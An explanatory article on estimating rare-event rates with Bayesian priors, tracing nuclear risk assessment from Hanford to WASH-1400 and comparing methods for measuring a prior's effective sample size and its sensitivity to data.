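# Prior dominance, effective prior sample size and prior-data conflict in rare-event estimation

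## How is the rate of a rare event estimated from expert judgment and few data?

Rare-event estimation is used in statistics and risk analysis for events too infrequent to count, such as the meltdown of a reactor core, the loss of a spacecraft at launch or a fatal reaction to a new drug. Analysts usually estimate a rate (accidents per year of operation) or a probability (failures per attempt). Regulators and engineers need these figures before a record of accidents exists, so they start from what experts believe and use Bayesian statistics to revise it as observations come in. Safety researchers now make similar estimates for accidents and catastrophes involving artificial intelligence.

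When an event is rare and the record is short, it can be hard to tell whether the final estimate reflects anything beyond the initial expert opinion.

### Why counting is not enough

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the observed amount of opportunity for the event, such as reactor-years, demands on a pump, or years that an AI model has been in use. Fifty events in 1,000 years give an estimated rate of 0.05 per year, accurate to within about 15%.

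If no event occurs in ten years, dividing events by years gives an estimated rate of zero, which is implausible. Ten years without an event are almost certain if the true rate is one in a million per year, and still 90% likely if it is one in a hundred. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above about 0.3 per year. One event in ten years is hardly more informative. It gives an estimate of 0.1 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0025 to 0.56. Showing from counts alone that a rate is below one in a million per year would take about three million years without an event.

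### From expert polls to the Reactor Safety Study

In 1950 a committee of experts worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, said that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its concerns, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). General Electric, which ran the site, tried to estimate the chance. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a series of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. The attempt failed within eight months, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company could not imagine all the paths to failure, its failure data did not suit the method, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

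For a 1957 study of accident consequences, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and reported a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value. Bartel writes that some of the experts refused to give any number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that there was one to give.

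Later estimates disagreed widely. For an update in the mid-1960s, a contractor working from limited operating data concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined judgment with failure data and system diagrams, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The commission's staff called the estimates useless and never published the update. A few years later, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when required at about one in 400 trillion, while the staff put the unreliability of the shutdown system at one in 1,000. Wellock quotes a senior adviser who complained of "fake probabilities".

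In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team's *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400, was published in final form in 1975. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies combine into a failure of the whole plant. This method suits rare events because it can draw on records of component failures, such as broken valves, when there are no records of the event itself, in this case a meltdown.

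Fault-tree analysis changed Rasmussen's estimate of accident risk. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, he gave the commission a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. The draft study of August 1974 put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, which contradicted the one-in-a-million figure regulators had long assumed. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once, and much less came from the large pipe break that engineers had designed against.

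Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed WASH-1400 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not say whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated its margins of error, partly because the data were inadequate. They still endorsed the method wherever analysts had either enough data or enough expertise to supply "credible subjective probabilities". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant. WASH-1400 had been the first to identify the importance of this kind of accident, and its reputation recovered.

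The panel's phrase about subjective probabilities points to a problem that fault trees leave unsolved. With a fault tree, analysts estimate rates for the parts of a plant instead of for the whole plant, but many parts have failed once or never. Analysts still have to combine judgment with a handful of observations, using a rule that others can check.

### Bayes' theorem

Risk analysts took that rule from Bayes' theorem. The NRC's *Evidence and Estimation*, a lecture from the agency's course on risk assessment, treats a probability as a description of what an assessor knows, so that it changes when the knowledge changes. Three terms do the work:

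- The **prior** is the probability distribution that expresses belief about the unknown rate before the analyst uses the data at hand.
- The **likelihood** is the probability of the data that the analyst observed, seen as a function of the unknown rate.
- The **posterior** is the distribution of belief after the update.

For an unknown rate λ, the theorem reads:

posterior(λ) = likelihood(λ) × prior(λ) / k

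The constant k only makes the posterior add up to one. Updating shifts weight from values of λ that made the observed data improbable to values that made them probable.

Analysts sometimes build the prior from the records of similar plants. Where no such records exist, they use elicitation, a structured procedure for turning an expert's judgment into a probability distribution. An analyst might ask for two rates, one that the expert thinks the true rate has only a 5% chance of falling below and one that the expert thinks it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and then fit a distribution to the answers. The most elaborate procedure that the NRC lecture covers comes from earthquake-hazard studies. The organisers train a panel of experts and hold workshops where the experts examine the evidence and defend and revise their judgments, while peer reviewers take part.

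Experts can still be wrong. The lecture warns that people underestimate their uncertainty, rely on whatever examples come to mind and adjust too little from a first guess. It also warns that users may treat the result of an elicitation as "the final solution".

### The two standard models

For most choices of prior, working out the posterior takes numerical integration. A conjugate prior avoids this, because its posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior and the update comes down to addition. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains reliability data for the NRC, lists the two standard pairs in its glossary: a gamma prior for Poisson data and a beta prior for binomial data. The NRC uses gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for failures on demand as inputs to its risk models of US plants. (Analysts also use lognormal priors, which are not conjugate and behave differently.)

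The Poisson model describes events that occur independently and at a constant rate λ. The probability of n events in an exposure t is:

P(n events) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

A gamma prior has two parameters, a shape a and a prior exposure b. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Multiplying this density by the likelihood gives something proportional to λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and exposure b + t. Hence:

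posterior mean = (a + n) / (b + t)

The shape acts like a number of events already seen, and the prior exposure like time already spent watching.

The binomial model describes separate trials, such as attempts to start a pump, each with the same failure probability p. A beta prior with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b). After n failures in m trials, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + n and b + m − n, and its mean is (a + n)/(a + b + m).

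Both posterior means are weighted averages of the prior mean and the observed rate. For the Poisson case, *Bayesian Analysis of Poisson Count Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the rearrangement, which in the present notation is:

(a + n)/(b + t) = [b/(b + t)] × (a/b) + [t/(b + t)] × (n/t)

The data therefore have weight t/(b + t), or m/(a + b + m) in the binomial case. This weight depends on the length of the record relative to the prior exposure, so a record that looks long to the people who collected it may still have little weight.

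The NRC lecture shows the effect by comparing a prior with a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.5 events per year and an "overconfident" prior with a range from 0.2 to 0.4. It updates each prior with one event in 10 years and, separately, with 10 events in 100 years. The observed rate is 0.1 per year in both cases. If both priors are gamma distributions, the means are as follows.

| 90% range of the prior (per year) | Prior mean | After 1 event in 10 years | After 10 events in 100 years |
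|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ten years of data barely shift the overconfident prior, and even after a century of data the estimate is still nearly twice the observed rate. The lecture recommends choosing the prior more carefully when the data are weaker. A prior that is too narrow makes the estimate insensitive to data, and one that is too broad discards knowledge and gives needlessly pessimistic results.

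When the event is only moderately rare, the arithmetic works well, and the estimate combines information from both the prior and the data. Another NRC course gives the example of a plant losing its outside power supply. The prior, drawn from the whole industry, has a mean of 0.036 events per year. The plant had one event in 9.2 years, and the posterior mean is 0.049. These means imply a prior exposure of a little over 40 years, so the plant's own record carries nearly a fifth of the weight.

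### A rate of one in 10,000

Now suppose experts put the rate of a much rarer event, a severe accident, at 1 in 10,000 per year. An analyst expresses their view as a gamma prior with shape 0.5 and a prior exposure of 5,000 years, which gives a mean of 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001. The experts do not look overconfident, since their 90% range runs from about 4 in 10 million to about 4 in 10,000 per year, nearly a thousandfold. The analyst then observes for ten years.

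If no event occurs, the posterior mean is 0.5/5,010 = 0.0000998 per year. Ten years of safe operation have lowered the estimate by 0.2%.

If one event occurs, the posterior mean is 1.5/5,010 = 0.000299 per year. The estimate has roughly tripled, to 3 in 10,000.

The data have the same weight in both cases, 10/5,010, or about 0.2%. Observing one event changes the estimate much more than observing none because one event in ten years is a rate of 0.1 per year, a thousand times the prior mean, and 0.2% of that rate is twice the prior mean. Even so, an analyst who used only the count would report 0.1 per year, more than 300 times the Bayesian estimate.

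These numbers illustrate the problem of prior dominance, in which no result the available exposure is likely to produce would change the estimate enough to matter. One event would triple the estimate, which would matter to most decisions. But if the prior is right, the chance of seeing at least one event in the ten years is about 1 in 1,000. In the other 999 cases, the analyst sees no events and reports an estimate only 0.2% lower than the experts' original one.

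This is reasonable if the experts have sound engineering reasons for their figure, because ten years without an event are weak evidence and should change the estimate little. But the same thing happens when the experts are badly wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times their figure, ten years would still pass without an event about 90% of the time, and the posterior mean would then be the same 0.0000998. If one event did occur, the estimate would rise to 3 in 10,000, which is still more than thirty times too low.

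## How much data is an expert's prior worth?

Statisticians measure a prior's strength by its effective sample size, which is the number of observations or amount of exposure that would carry as much information as the prior. This puts expert opinion and data in the same unit. According to *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008), a prior worth one observation is reasonable when there are ten observations to analyse, but a prior worth 20 dominates the result. An analyst can compute the effective sample size before any data arrive because it depends only on the prior and the kind of data expected. It measures how much information the prior holds, which *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2021) distinguishes from the prior's effect on a particular result.

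### Pseudo-events and pseudo-exposure

The effective sample size of a gamma prior needs no computation, because the prior's two parameters act like imaginary data. The shape a is a number of pseudo-events, and the prior exposure b is an amount of pseudo-exposure. The experts who put a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 per year have a prior worth half a pseudo-event in 5,000 pseudo-years.

The convention is to report only the exposure. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, give b as the standard effective sample size of a gamma prior for Poisson data, which makes the experts' prior worth 5,000 years. That figure correctly predicts that ten quiet years will hardly matter. It gives no hint that one accident would triple the estimate. The reason is easier to see with the update split into two factors:

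posterior mean = prior mean × [b/(b + t)] × [(a + n)/a]

Years without events add to the prior's 5,000 years of pseudo-exposure, so halving the estimate would take 5,000 quiet years. An event adds to the prior's 0.5 pseudo-events, so one event multiplies the estimate by 1.5/0.5, or three. A prior with five pseudo-events in 5,000 years would have the same effective sample size of 5,000 years, but one event would raise its estimate by only a fifth.

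When an event is rare, a prior can be worth thousands of years of exposure but less than one event. The number of pseudo-events is the prior mean times the pseudo-exposure, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, 5,000 years of pseudo-exposure contain only half an event. If the event happened ten times a year, the same pseudo-exposure would contain 50,000 pseudo-events, and one event more or less would make almost no difference to the estimate.

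The experts' prior is worth 5,000 observations if an observation is a year, but only half an observation if it is an accident. Morita and colleagues define effective sample size as a property of a prior and a likelihood together, so it depends on what counts as an observation. If the data are waiting times between events, each observation is one event, and the effective sample size of a gamma prior is its shape. The source file *R/mixess.R* in the statistics package RBesT returns the pseudo-exposure for Poisson counts and the shape for waiting times.

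A shape of one half is also a standard choice in nuclear risk analysis when an analyst has a mean and wants to assume as little else as possible. The pseudo-exposure is then half a pseudo-event divided by the mean, which gives 500,000 years for a mean of one in a million per year. So even a prior chosen for its vagueness can outweigh any event-free record collected within a human lifetime.

Priors for more frequent failures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the NRC's example of a plant losing outside power, the prior holds 1.58 pseudo-events in 44 reactor-years. The same course's prior for equipment failing while running holds 1.32 pseudo-events in 1,137 hours. Its prior for a failure to start is a beta distribution with parameters 0.957 and 190, or about one failure in 191 attempts. All three hold roughly one pseudo-event, so one new failure multiplies each estimate by between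 1.6 and 2, before a small reduction for the added exposure.

For a beta prior, the usual effective sample size is the sum of the two parameters. Suppose the experts gave a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt, and the analyst expressed it as Beta(0.5, 4999.5). The nominal sample size is 5,000 attempts, but it consists of 4,999.5 pseudo-successes and only half a pseudo-failure. Ten successful attempts would lower the estimate by 0.2%, whereas one failure in ten attempts would triple it, as in the gamma case.

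The choice of unit affects how much data an analyst should plan to collect. For network models in psychology, *What is your Prior Worth?* (Arena, Waldorp and Marsman, 2026) proposes finding the smallest sample in which the data carry more information than the prior. For the severe accident, this rule requires more than 5,000 years of observation if the analyst measures information in years, but only one accident if the analyst measures it in events.

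### Priors with no counts to read off

Lognormal priors, heavy-tailed priors and mixtures have no parameters that can be read as counts. For these priors, statisticians ask what imaginary data would turn a vague prior into the expert's prior. They have to start from a vague prior because no prior is entirely free of information.

In Clarke's 1996 method, as Jones and colleagues describe it, the analyst updates the vague prior with different imaginary data sets and chooses the one whose posterior is closest to the expert's prior. The closest posterior is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, averaged over the expert's prior. The effective sample size is the number of observations in the chosen data set.

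The method expresses an expert's prior as equivalent data. If the vague prior is the Jeffreys prior, a common default whose density for a Poisson rate λ is proportional to 1/√λ, then updating it with 5,000 accident-free years gives exactly the gamma prior with shape 0.5 and exposure 5,000. On this reading, the half-event comes from the default, and the experts contribute only the 5,000 accident-free years. An analyst could fairly ask them what knowledge they have that is as informative as such a record.

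Morita and colleagues match the curvature of two distributions instead. Curvature is minus the second derivative of the log density. It is large where a distribution has a sharp peak, and for a normal distribution it equals one over the variance. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a vague prior with the same mean as the expert's prior and a far larger variance. For a gamma prior, this means dividing both parameters by a large constant, such as 10,000.
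2. Update the vague prior with m imaginary observations, averaging over the data that the expert's prior leads one to expect.
3. Compute the curvature of the result, and of the expert's prior, at the prior mean.
4. Take the m that brings the two curvatures closest together.

For the accident rate, this can be calculated by hand. At the prior mean λ̄, the curvature of the experts' prior is (a − 1)/λ̄², and the curvature of the vague prior is almost exactly −1/λ̄². On average, t years of data add t/λ̄ to the vague prior's curvature. The two curvatures are equal when t = a/λ̄, which is b, or 5,000 years.

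The choice of curvature at the mean has no deep justification. Morita and colleagues also tried the mode, variances and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they kept the version that best reproduced the accepted answers in standard cases, such as an effective sample size of ten for a Beta(3, 7) prior. This agreement does not establish which method to trust in harder cases.

Moment matching is much simpler. The analyst computes the mean and variance of the expert's prior, finds the conjugate distribution that shares them, and reads off its effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size for a Conjugate Prior*, a manual page for the RBesT package, works through the steps for a mixture of beta distributions. For a rate, the pseudo-exposure is the mean divided by the variance, and the pseudo-events are the squared mean divided by the variance. The method has the advantage of giving both numbers, but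 a long tail can inflate the variance and make a prior look almost worthless.

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a fourth method, the expected local-information-ratio, or ELIR. At each possible value θ of the unknown quantity, it divides the curvature of the log prior by the Fisher information, which is the curvature that one observation contributes on average if θ is the true value. It then averages the ratio over the whole prior:

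effective sample size = average over the prior of [curvature of log prior at θ / Fisher information at θ]

Morita's method looks at one point of the prior, and ELIR looks at all of them.

### Predictive consistency

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed predictive consistency as a test for choosing between methods when the standard cases give no basis for choosing. The test requires that the expected effective sample size of the posterior, minus the number of new observations, equal the effective sample size of the prior. For example, if a prior is worth 50 observations and a researcher plans to collect 100 more, the researcher should expect the posterior to be worth 150. This expectation is taken over the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of new data implied by the prior and the model together.

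ELIR passes because the log posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, so their curvatures add. On average, N new observations contribute N times the Fisher information of one observation. Dividing by the Fisher information of one observation therefore gives the original ratio plus N.

Neuenschwander and colleagues used normal data with a variance of 100 and a Student-t prior with a scale of one to show that other methods fail. A Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, which grow heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. A normal prior of the same scale would be worth 100 observations. Their variance-ratio method divides the average sampling variance of one observation by the variance of the prior, and it behaves much like moment matching.

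| Degrees of freedom | Variance ratio | Morita | ELIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | undefined | 150 | 60 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| 4 | 50 | 125 | 71 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 75 |
| 10 | 80 | 110 | 85 |
| 50 | 96 | 102 | 96 |

With three degrees of freedom, the methods' results differ by a factor of four. The heavy tails increase the variance, which lowers the variance ratio. The distribution also has a sharper peak than a normal distribution, which raises Morita's figure. Under Morita's method, a prior with heavier tails therefore counts as more informative, even though analysts choose heavy tails so that data can override the prior.

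The consistency test shows both errors. Neuenschwander and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets for each case. With three degrees of freedom and ten new observations, the variance ratio gave a prior sample size of 33, but the expected posterior sample size minus ten was 48. Morita's method gave 133 and 110, and ELIR gave 67 for both. With 1,000 new observations, all the methods gave posterior values, minus the 1,000, of 67 to 70, close to ELIR's answer. A simplified version of Morita's method that uses the mode also failed the test, as did a precision-ratio method, which uses the inverse of the prior variance.

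Effective sample size is harder to define for mixture priors. Neuenschwander and colleagues tried an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 2, again with a sampling variance of 100. Each component alone is worth 25 observations. The mixture is worth 12.5 by the variance ratio, 13.7 by ELIR and 0 by Morita's method, because the density has zero curvature at the mean. *R/mixess.R* prints a warning that the concept is "ill-defined" for distributions with several peaks.

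The effective sample size of a prior can depend heavily on the method used to calculate it, as a trial of secukinumab in patients with a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine shows. The trial gave only six patients a placebo because eight earlier trials had measured the placebo response. Those trials had 513 placebo patients, with response rates from 12% to 37%. Because the trials disagreed, the prior that the statisticians built from them was worth far fewer than 513 patients. ELIR gave 36 patients when they approximated the prior by two beta distributions and 38 when they used three. The variance ratio gave 26. Morita's method gave 26, 57 and 91 as the number of beta distributions rose from one to three, although the two- and three-part approximations were almost the same curve.

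Analysts sometimes add a vague component to a prior in case the expert is wrong. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) notes that this generally lowers the effective sample size. In *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017) prove the same for their own class of mixtures under mild conditions. The size of the measured drop depends on the method used to calculate effective sample size.

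### What the methods give for a rare event

Most published comparisons use clinical trials, which estimate response rates of around 20%, and rare events are harder. The table below applies the formulas to the experts' gamma prior for the severe accident and to a lognormal prior with the same 90% interval, from about 4 in 10 million to about 4 in 10,000 per year. The lognormal prior's mean, 1.1 in 10,000 per year, is almost the same as the gamma prior's.

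| Method | Gamma prior (years) | Lognormal prior (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 5,000 | about 116 |
| Morita, with a vague gamma prior | 5,000 | 0 |
| Morita, with a vague lognormal prior | 10,000 | about 2,100 |
| ELIR, computed on the logarithm of the rate | 5,000 | about 166,000 |

An expert who gave only the interval would have no reason to prefer one column to the other, and the positive estimates in the lognormal column differ by more than a thousandfold. Moment matching gives a low estimate because the long upper tail dominates the variance. ELIR gives a high one because its average includes very low rates. If the true rate were one in a billion, a year of observation would provide almost no information about its logarithm, so matching the prior's information at that rate would take an enormous number of years. ELIR's predictive consistency doesn't help an analyst who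 wants to know how much ten years of data could change this prior.

Even the values in the gamma column are uncertain when the shape parameter is small. Neuenschwander and colleagues remark that the choice of vague prior in Morita's method makes little difference "except for very small a". With a shape of one half, the choice doubles the effective sample size. ELIR, when computed on the rate itself, is undefined for shapes below one because the average of 1/λ is infinite.

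The same happens with Beta(0.5, 4999.5). *R/mixess.R* stops with an error if asked to compute ELIR for a beta distribution with a parameter below one. Since July 2023, RBesT has by default kept the parameters of fitted beta components above one so that ELIR stays finite. For a probability near 1 in 10,000, this default gives each fitted component more than one pseudo-failure, and so a nominal sample size above 10,000.

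Neuenschwander and colleagues show that a beta prior whose first parameter is exactly one and whose second is above one has an ELIR of one when the analyst works with the probability directly. Beta(1, 9999), with a nominal sample size of 10,000, is therefore worth a single observation. After ten attempts without a failure, which has a 99.9% probability under the prior, the posterior is still worth one observation. After ten attempts with one failure, it is worth 10,010. The average over possible data is 11, the prior's one observation plus the ten attempts. The prior therefore passes the consistency test, although for rare events such an average may not be close to any value the analyst will actually get.

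Computing ELIR on the log-odds avoids the problem and restores the nominal figures of 5,000 and 10,000. But once again, a single figure in attempts or years doesn't show how few events the prior contains. For gamma and beta priors, reporting pseudo-events and pseudo-exposure is more informative than using any of the general methods.

### Reading the figure off an expert's interval

Experts rarely state the shape and pseudo-exposure of a gamma prior. They give a range, and the analyst has to derive the parameters from it. The ratio between the top and bottom of the prior's 90% interval depends only on the shape, so the analyst first finds the shape that produces the expert's ratio, then chooses the pseudo-exposure that makes the interval's endpoints match the expert's.

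One of the two priors in the NRC lecture ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 events per year, a ratio of ten, which gives 2.4 pseudo-events (the shape) in 11 years of pseudo-exposure. The other, "overconfident" prior ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, a ratio of two, which gives 23 pseudo-events in 78 years. The narrower range is therefore worth almost ten times as many events, although it looks only modestly more precise.

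When the rate is low, the same claim is equivalent to an implausibly long period of observation. The next table keeps the mean at 1 in 10,000 per year and varies only how precisely the experts claim to know it.

| Top of 90% interval divided by bottom | Pseudo-events | Pseudo-exposure (years) | Mean after one event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| about 60 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
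| 10 | 2.4 | 24,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 23 | 230,000 | 1.04 in 10,000 |

An expert who is sure of the rate to within a factor of two is claiming to know as much as someone who had observed 23 accidents in 230,000 years. The first real accident would then raise the estimate by only 4%.

For intervals with a ratio of about ten or less, a short formula gives a fair approximation. The logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the shape, and a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so:

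pseudo-events ≈ (3.29 / ln(top/bottom))²

An expert whose interval is half as wide as it should be, on a logarithmic scale, claims about four times as many events as the evidence supports, because the implied number of events varies roughly with the inverse square of the interval's width. If the mean is unchanged, the expert also claims about four times as many years. Probabilities follow a similar rule, because a beta prior with mean p and effective sample size m has variance p(1 − p)/(m + 1). *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses this formula to set priors from a mean and a sample size. Halving the standard deviation of Beta(0.5, 4999.5) while keeping its mean raises the nominal sample size from 5,000 to about 20,000.

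According to the NRC lecture, people tend to underestimate their own uncertainty, so an effective sample size calculated from a stated interval will often be too high, and the calculation cannot correct for this. *Had enough of experts?* (2024), which draws priors from language models, describes effective sample size as a measure of how concentrated a prior is and uses separate scores to check the prior against data. A narrow prior has a large effective sample size even if it is centred on the wrong value.

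The figure can still help to catch overconfidence if the analyst shows it to the expert. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, on very rare diseases, recommends showing experts the strength of their opinion as an equivalent number of observations. Morita and colleagues give an example from a trial of two cancer drugs in combination. The priors for each drug alone were worth 547 and 756 patients. If the expert's knowledge came from earlier trials with around 100 patients each, they write, these figures should prompt the expert to revise the answers. (In the actual trial, doctors had enough experience with each drug to justify them.)

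The same check is harder to run on a severe accident, because the experts have no earlier trials to count. Their estimate usually rests on engineering arguments, component data and analogy, and someone has to judge whether this evidence is as informative as 5,000 years of observation.

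## How can one tell whether a particular result depends on the prior?

A prior with a fixed effective sample size can change one estimate greatly and leave another unchanged. Suppose a prior holds five pseudo-events in 50 pseudo-years, so its effective sample size is 50 years, and a plant then runs for 50 years. If the plant has five events, the observed rate and the posterior mean are both 0.1 per year, and the prior only narrows the uncertainty. If the plant has 20 events, the observed rate is 0.4 per year, and the prior lowers the estimate to a posterior mean of 0.25.

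### Counting the effect in observations

Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, compare two analyses, one with the expert's prior and one with a baseline prior that an analyst would use without expert knowledge. They calculate how many more observations the baseline analysis would need to be as accurate as the analysis with the expert's prior. Their measure of inaccuracy is the variance of the posterior plus the squared distance between its mean and the true value. Since the true value is unknown, they substitute the baseline estimate from the full data set. They then average the comparison over many small subsamples of the data.

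The result can be negative, because a badly placed prior can do more harm than its information does good. For normal data with a known variance, a formula gives the number of observations that the prior adds to a sample of k:

observations added = k × [1 / (r × (1 + (1 − r)(d² − 1)/2)) − 1]

Here r is the data's share of the total, k divided by the sum of k and the prior's nominal sample size, and d is the distance from the prior mean to the truth, in prior standard deviations. Reimherr and colleagues tried a prior worth four observations with samples of 20, so r is 20/24. If the prior mean is four standard deviations from the truth, the formula gives about −9, meaning the prior cancels the information from about nine of the 20 real observations. At one standard deviation the prior adds exactly its nominal four observations, and if its mean is correct, it adds about six.

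The answer also depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. In a simulation of waiting times between events, Reimherr and colleagues used a gamma prior with a mean rate of 1 when the true rate was 2. With 20 observations, using the prior was equivalent to adding 13 observations when estimating the rate, but to removing about five when estimating the average waiting time. A risk analyst who switches from "accidents per year" to "years per accident" could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same prior.

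This method needs a fairly large data set, because it draws subsamples from the data and treats the full set as the truth. A record of ten years without an accident is not enough for either purpose, since every subsample also contains no accidents.

Jones and colleagues avoid the subsampling by keeping the observed data fixed. They simulate further observations from the posterior that the expert's prior produced, and add them to the baseline analysis until its posterior is as close as possible to the expert's. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The prior's observed effective sample size is the average number of observations added over many simulations.

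They tested a normal prior with a nominal size of ten on 300 simulated data sets of 20 observations each. The observed size ranged from about 10.5, when the data's mean matched the prior's, to about 14.5, when the two were furthest apart. In another test they drew samples of 20 births from a medical data set and used a prior with a nominal size of eight, centred on equal numbers of girls and boys. The observed size was about 7.5 for samples that were half girls and about 12 for a sample with only two girls.

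These figures vary because a prior both narrows the posterior and shifts its centre toward the prior mean. The narrowing is the same for every normal data set of a given size, but the shift grows with the gap between the data's mean and the prior mean. In the normal example, the shift is always a third of that gap.

The two methods give different results for a prior whose mean is exactly right. Reimherr and colleagues assign it an effective sample size above its nominal one because it makes the estimate unusually accurate. Jones and colleagues assign it one of their lowest values because it barely changes the result, so their method is the better measure of whether a result depends on the prior.

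For the severe accident, the match can be exact, because the experts' prior is equivalent to the Jeffreys prior plus 5,000 accident-free years. But the simulated years may include accidents. If the experts' posterior is right, the chance of 5,000 more accident-free years is 71% after an accident-free decade and 35% after a decade with one accident. The number of extra years needed therefore varies widely between simulations, and this variation is lost if only the average is reported.

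### Repeating the analysis with other priors

A simpler test is to change the prior and see whether the result changes. The NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) does this for one event in 4.89 reactor-years, an observed rate of 0.20 per year.

| Prior | Where it comes from | Posterior mean (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | a mathematical rule, with no knowledge of reactors | 0.31 |
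| Industry | the records of other plants | 0.16 |
| Constrained noninformative | the industry mean and nothing else | 0.18 |

The Jeffreys prior follows from a rule that gives equivalent results whether the analyst works with rates, waiting times or another scale. For a Poisson rate, it effectively adds half an event and no observation time, so the posterior mean is 1.5/4.89, or 0.31. This is 50% higher than the observed rate, so even a prior designed to contain no information has a clear effect when there is only one event.

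The constrained noninformative prior is a gamma prior with a shape of one half that nuclear analysts use when they trust little prior information beyond a mean. For a Poisson rate, it is as spread out as that mean allows on the square-root scale, where the Jeffreys prior is flat. The posterior mean of 0.18 implies a pseudo-exposure of about 3.4 years and an industry mean of about 0.15 per year. The full industry prior has the same mean but more pseudo-exposure, so its posterior mean is closer to the industry mean.

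The estimates under the three priors differ by a factor of two. Whether that matters depends on the decision. All three meet a limit of one event per year, but not all of them meet a limit of 0.25.

For the severe accident, the same comparison is much less reassuring. After ten years without an accident, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/10, or 0.05 per year, which is 500 times the experts' estimate. The experts' figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore comes almost entirely from the prior. An analyst who compared it only with a constrained noninformative prior would miss this, because with a mean of 1 in 10,000 that prior is identical to the one the analyst already has. The two results would agree because both depend on the same expert mean, about which the data provide little evidence.

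### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Comparisons of this kind depend on which alternatives the analyst thinks to try. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a standard method that works for almost any prior. They raise the prior density to a power α close to one, which strengthens the prior if α is above one and weakens it if α is below one. They then do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations. The analyst doesn't have to refit the model, because reweighting the existing posterior sample gives a good approximation.

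The pattern of changes suggests a diagnosis:

- If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate the result.
- If the prior matters and the likelihood hardly does, the data are weak relative to the prior.
- If both matter, the prior and the data may be in conflict.

Raising a gamma prior with shape a and exposure b to the power α, then normalizing, gives a gamma prior with shape αa − α + 1 and exposure αb. The next table shows this for the severe accident, with α = 0.8 and α = 1.25.

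| Change | Mean after no event in ten years (per 10,000 years) | Mean after one event (per 10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| Prior weakened | 1.50 | 3.99 |
| Prior strengthened | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| Likelihood weakened | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Likelihood strengthened | 1.00 | 3.49 |

After ten years without an accident, the estimate depends on the prior but not, to two decimal places, on the likelihood. After one accident it depends on both, since a stronger prior lowers the estimate and a stronger likelihood raises it. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a case similar to the accident-free one, in which a researcher expects a rate near 1 in 1,000 and collects 100 observations without an event.

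The first column also shows a weakness of the method. If the analyst describes the prior as a distribution for the logarithm of the rate, the same powers multiply both a and b by α. The prior mean then stays at 1 in 10,000, and the posterior mean barely changes. The prior's influence shows only in the width of the posterior. Kallioinen and colleagues' main index accounts for width because it compares whole distributions. It measures how much the posterior changes, on a scale from zero to one, for each doubling of the power. They treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations.

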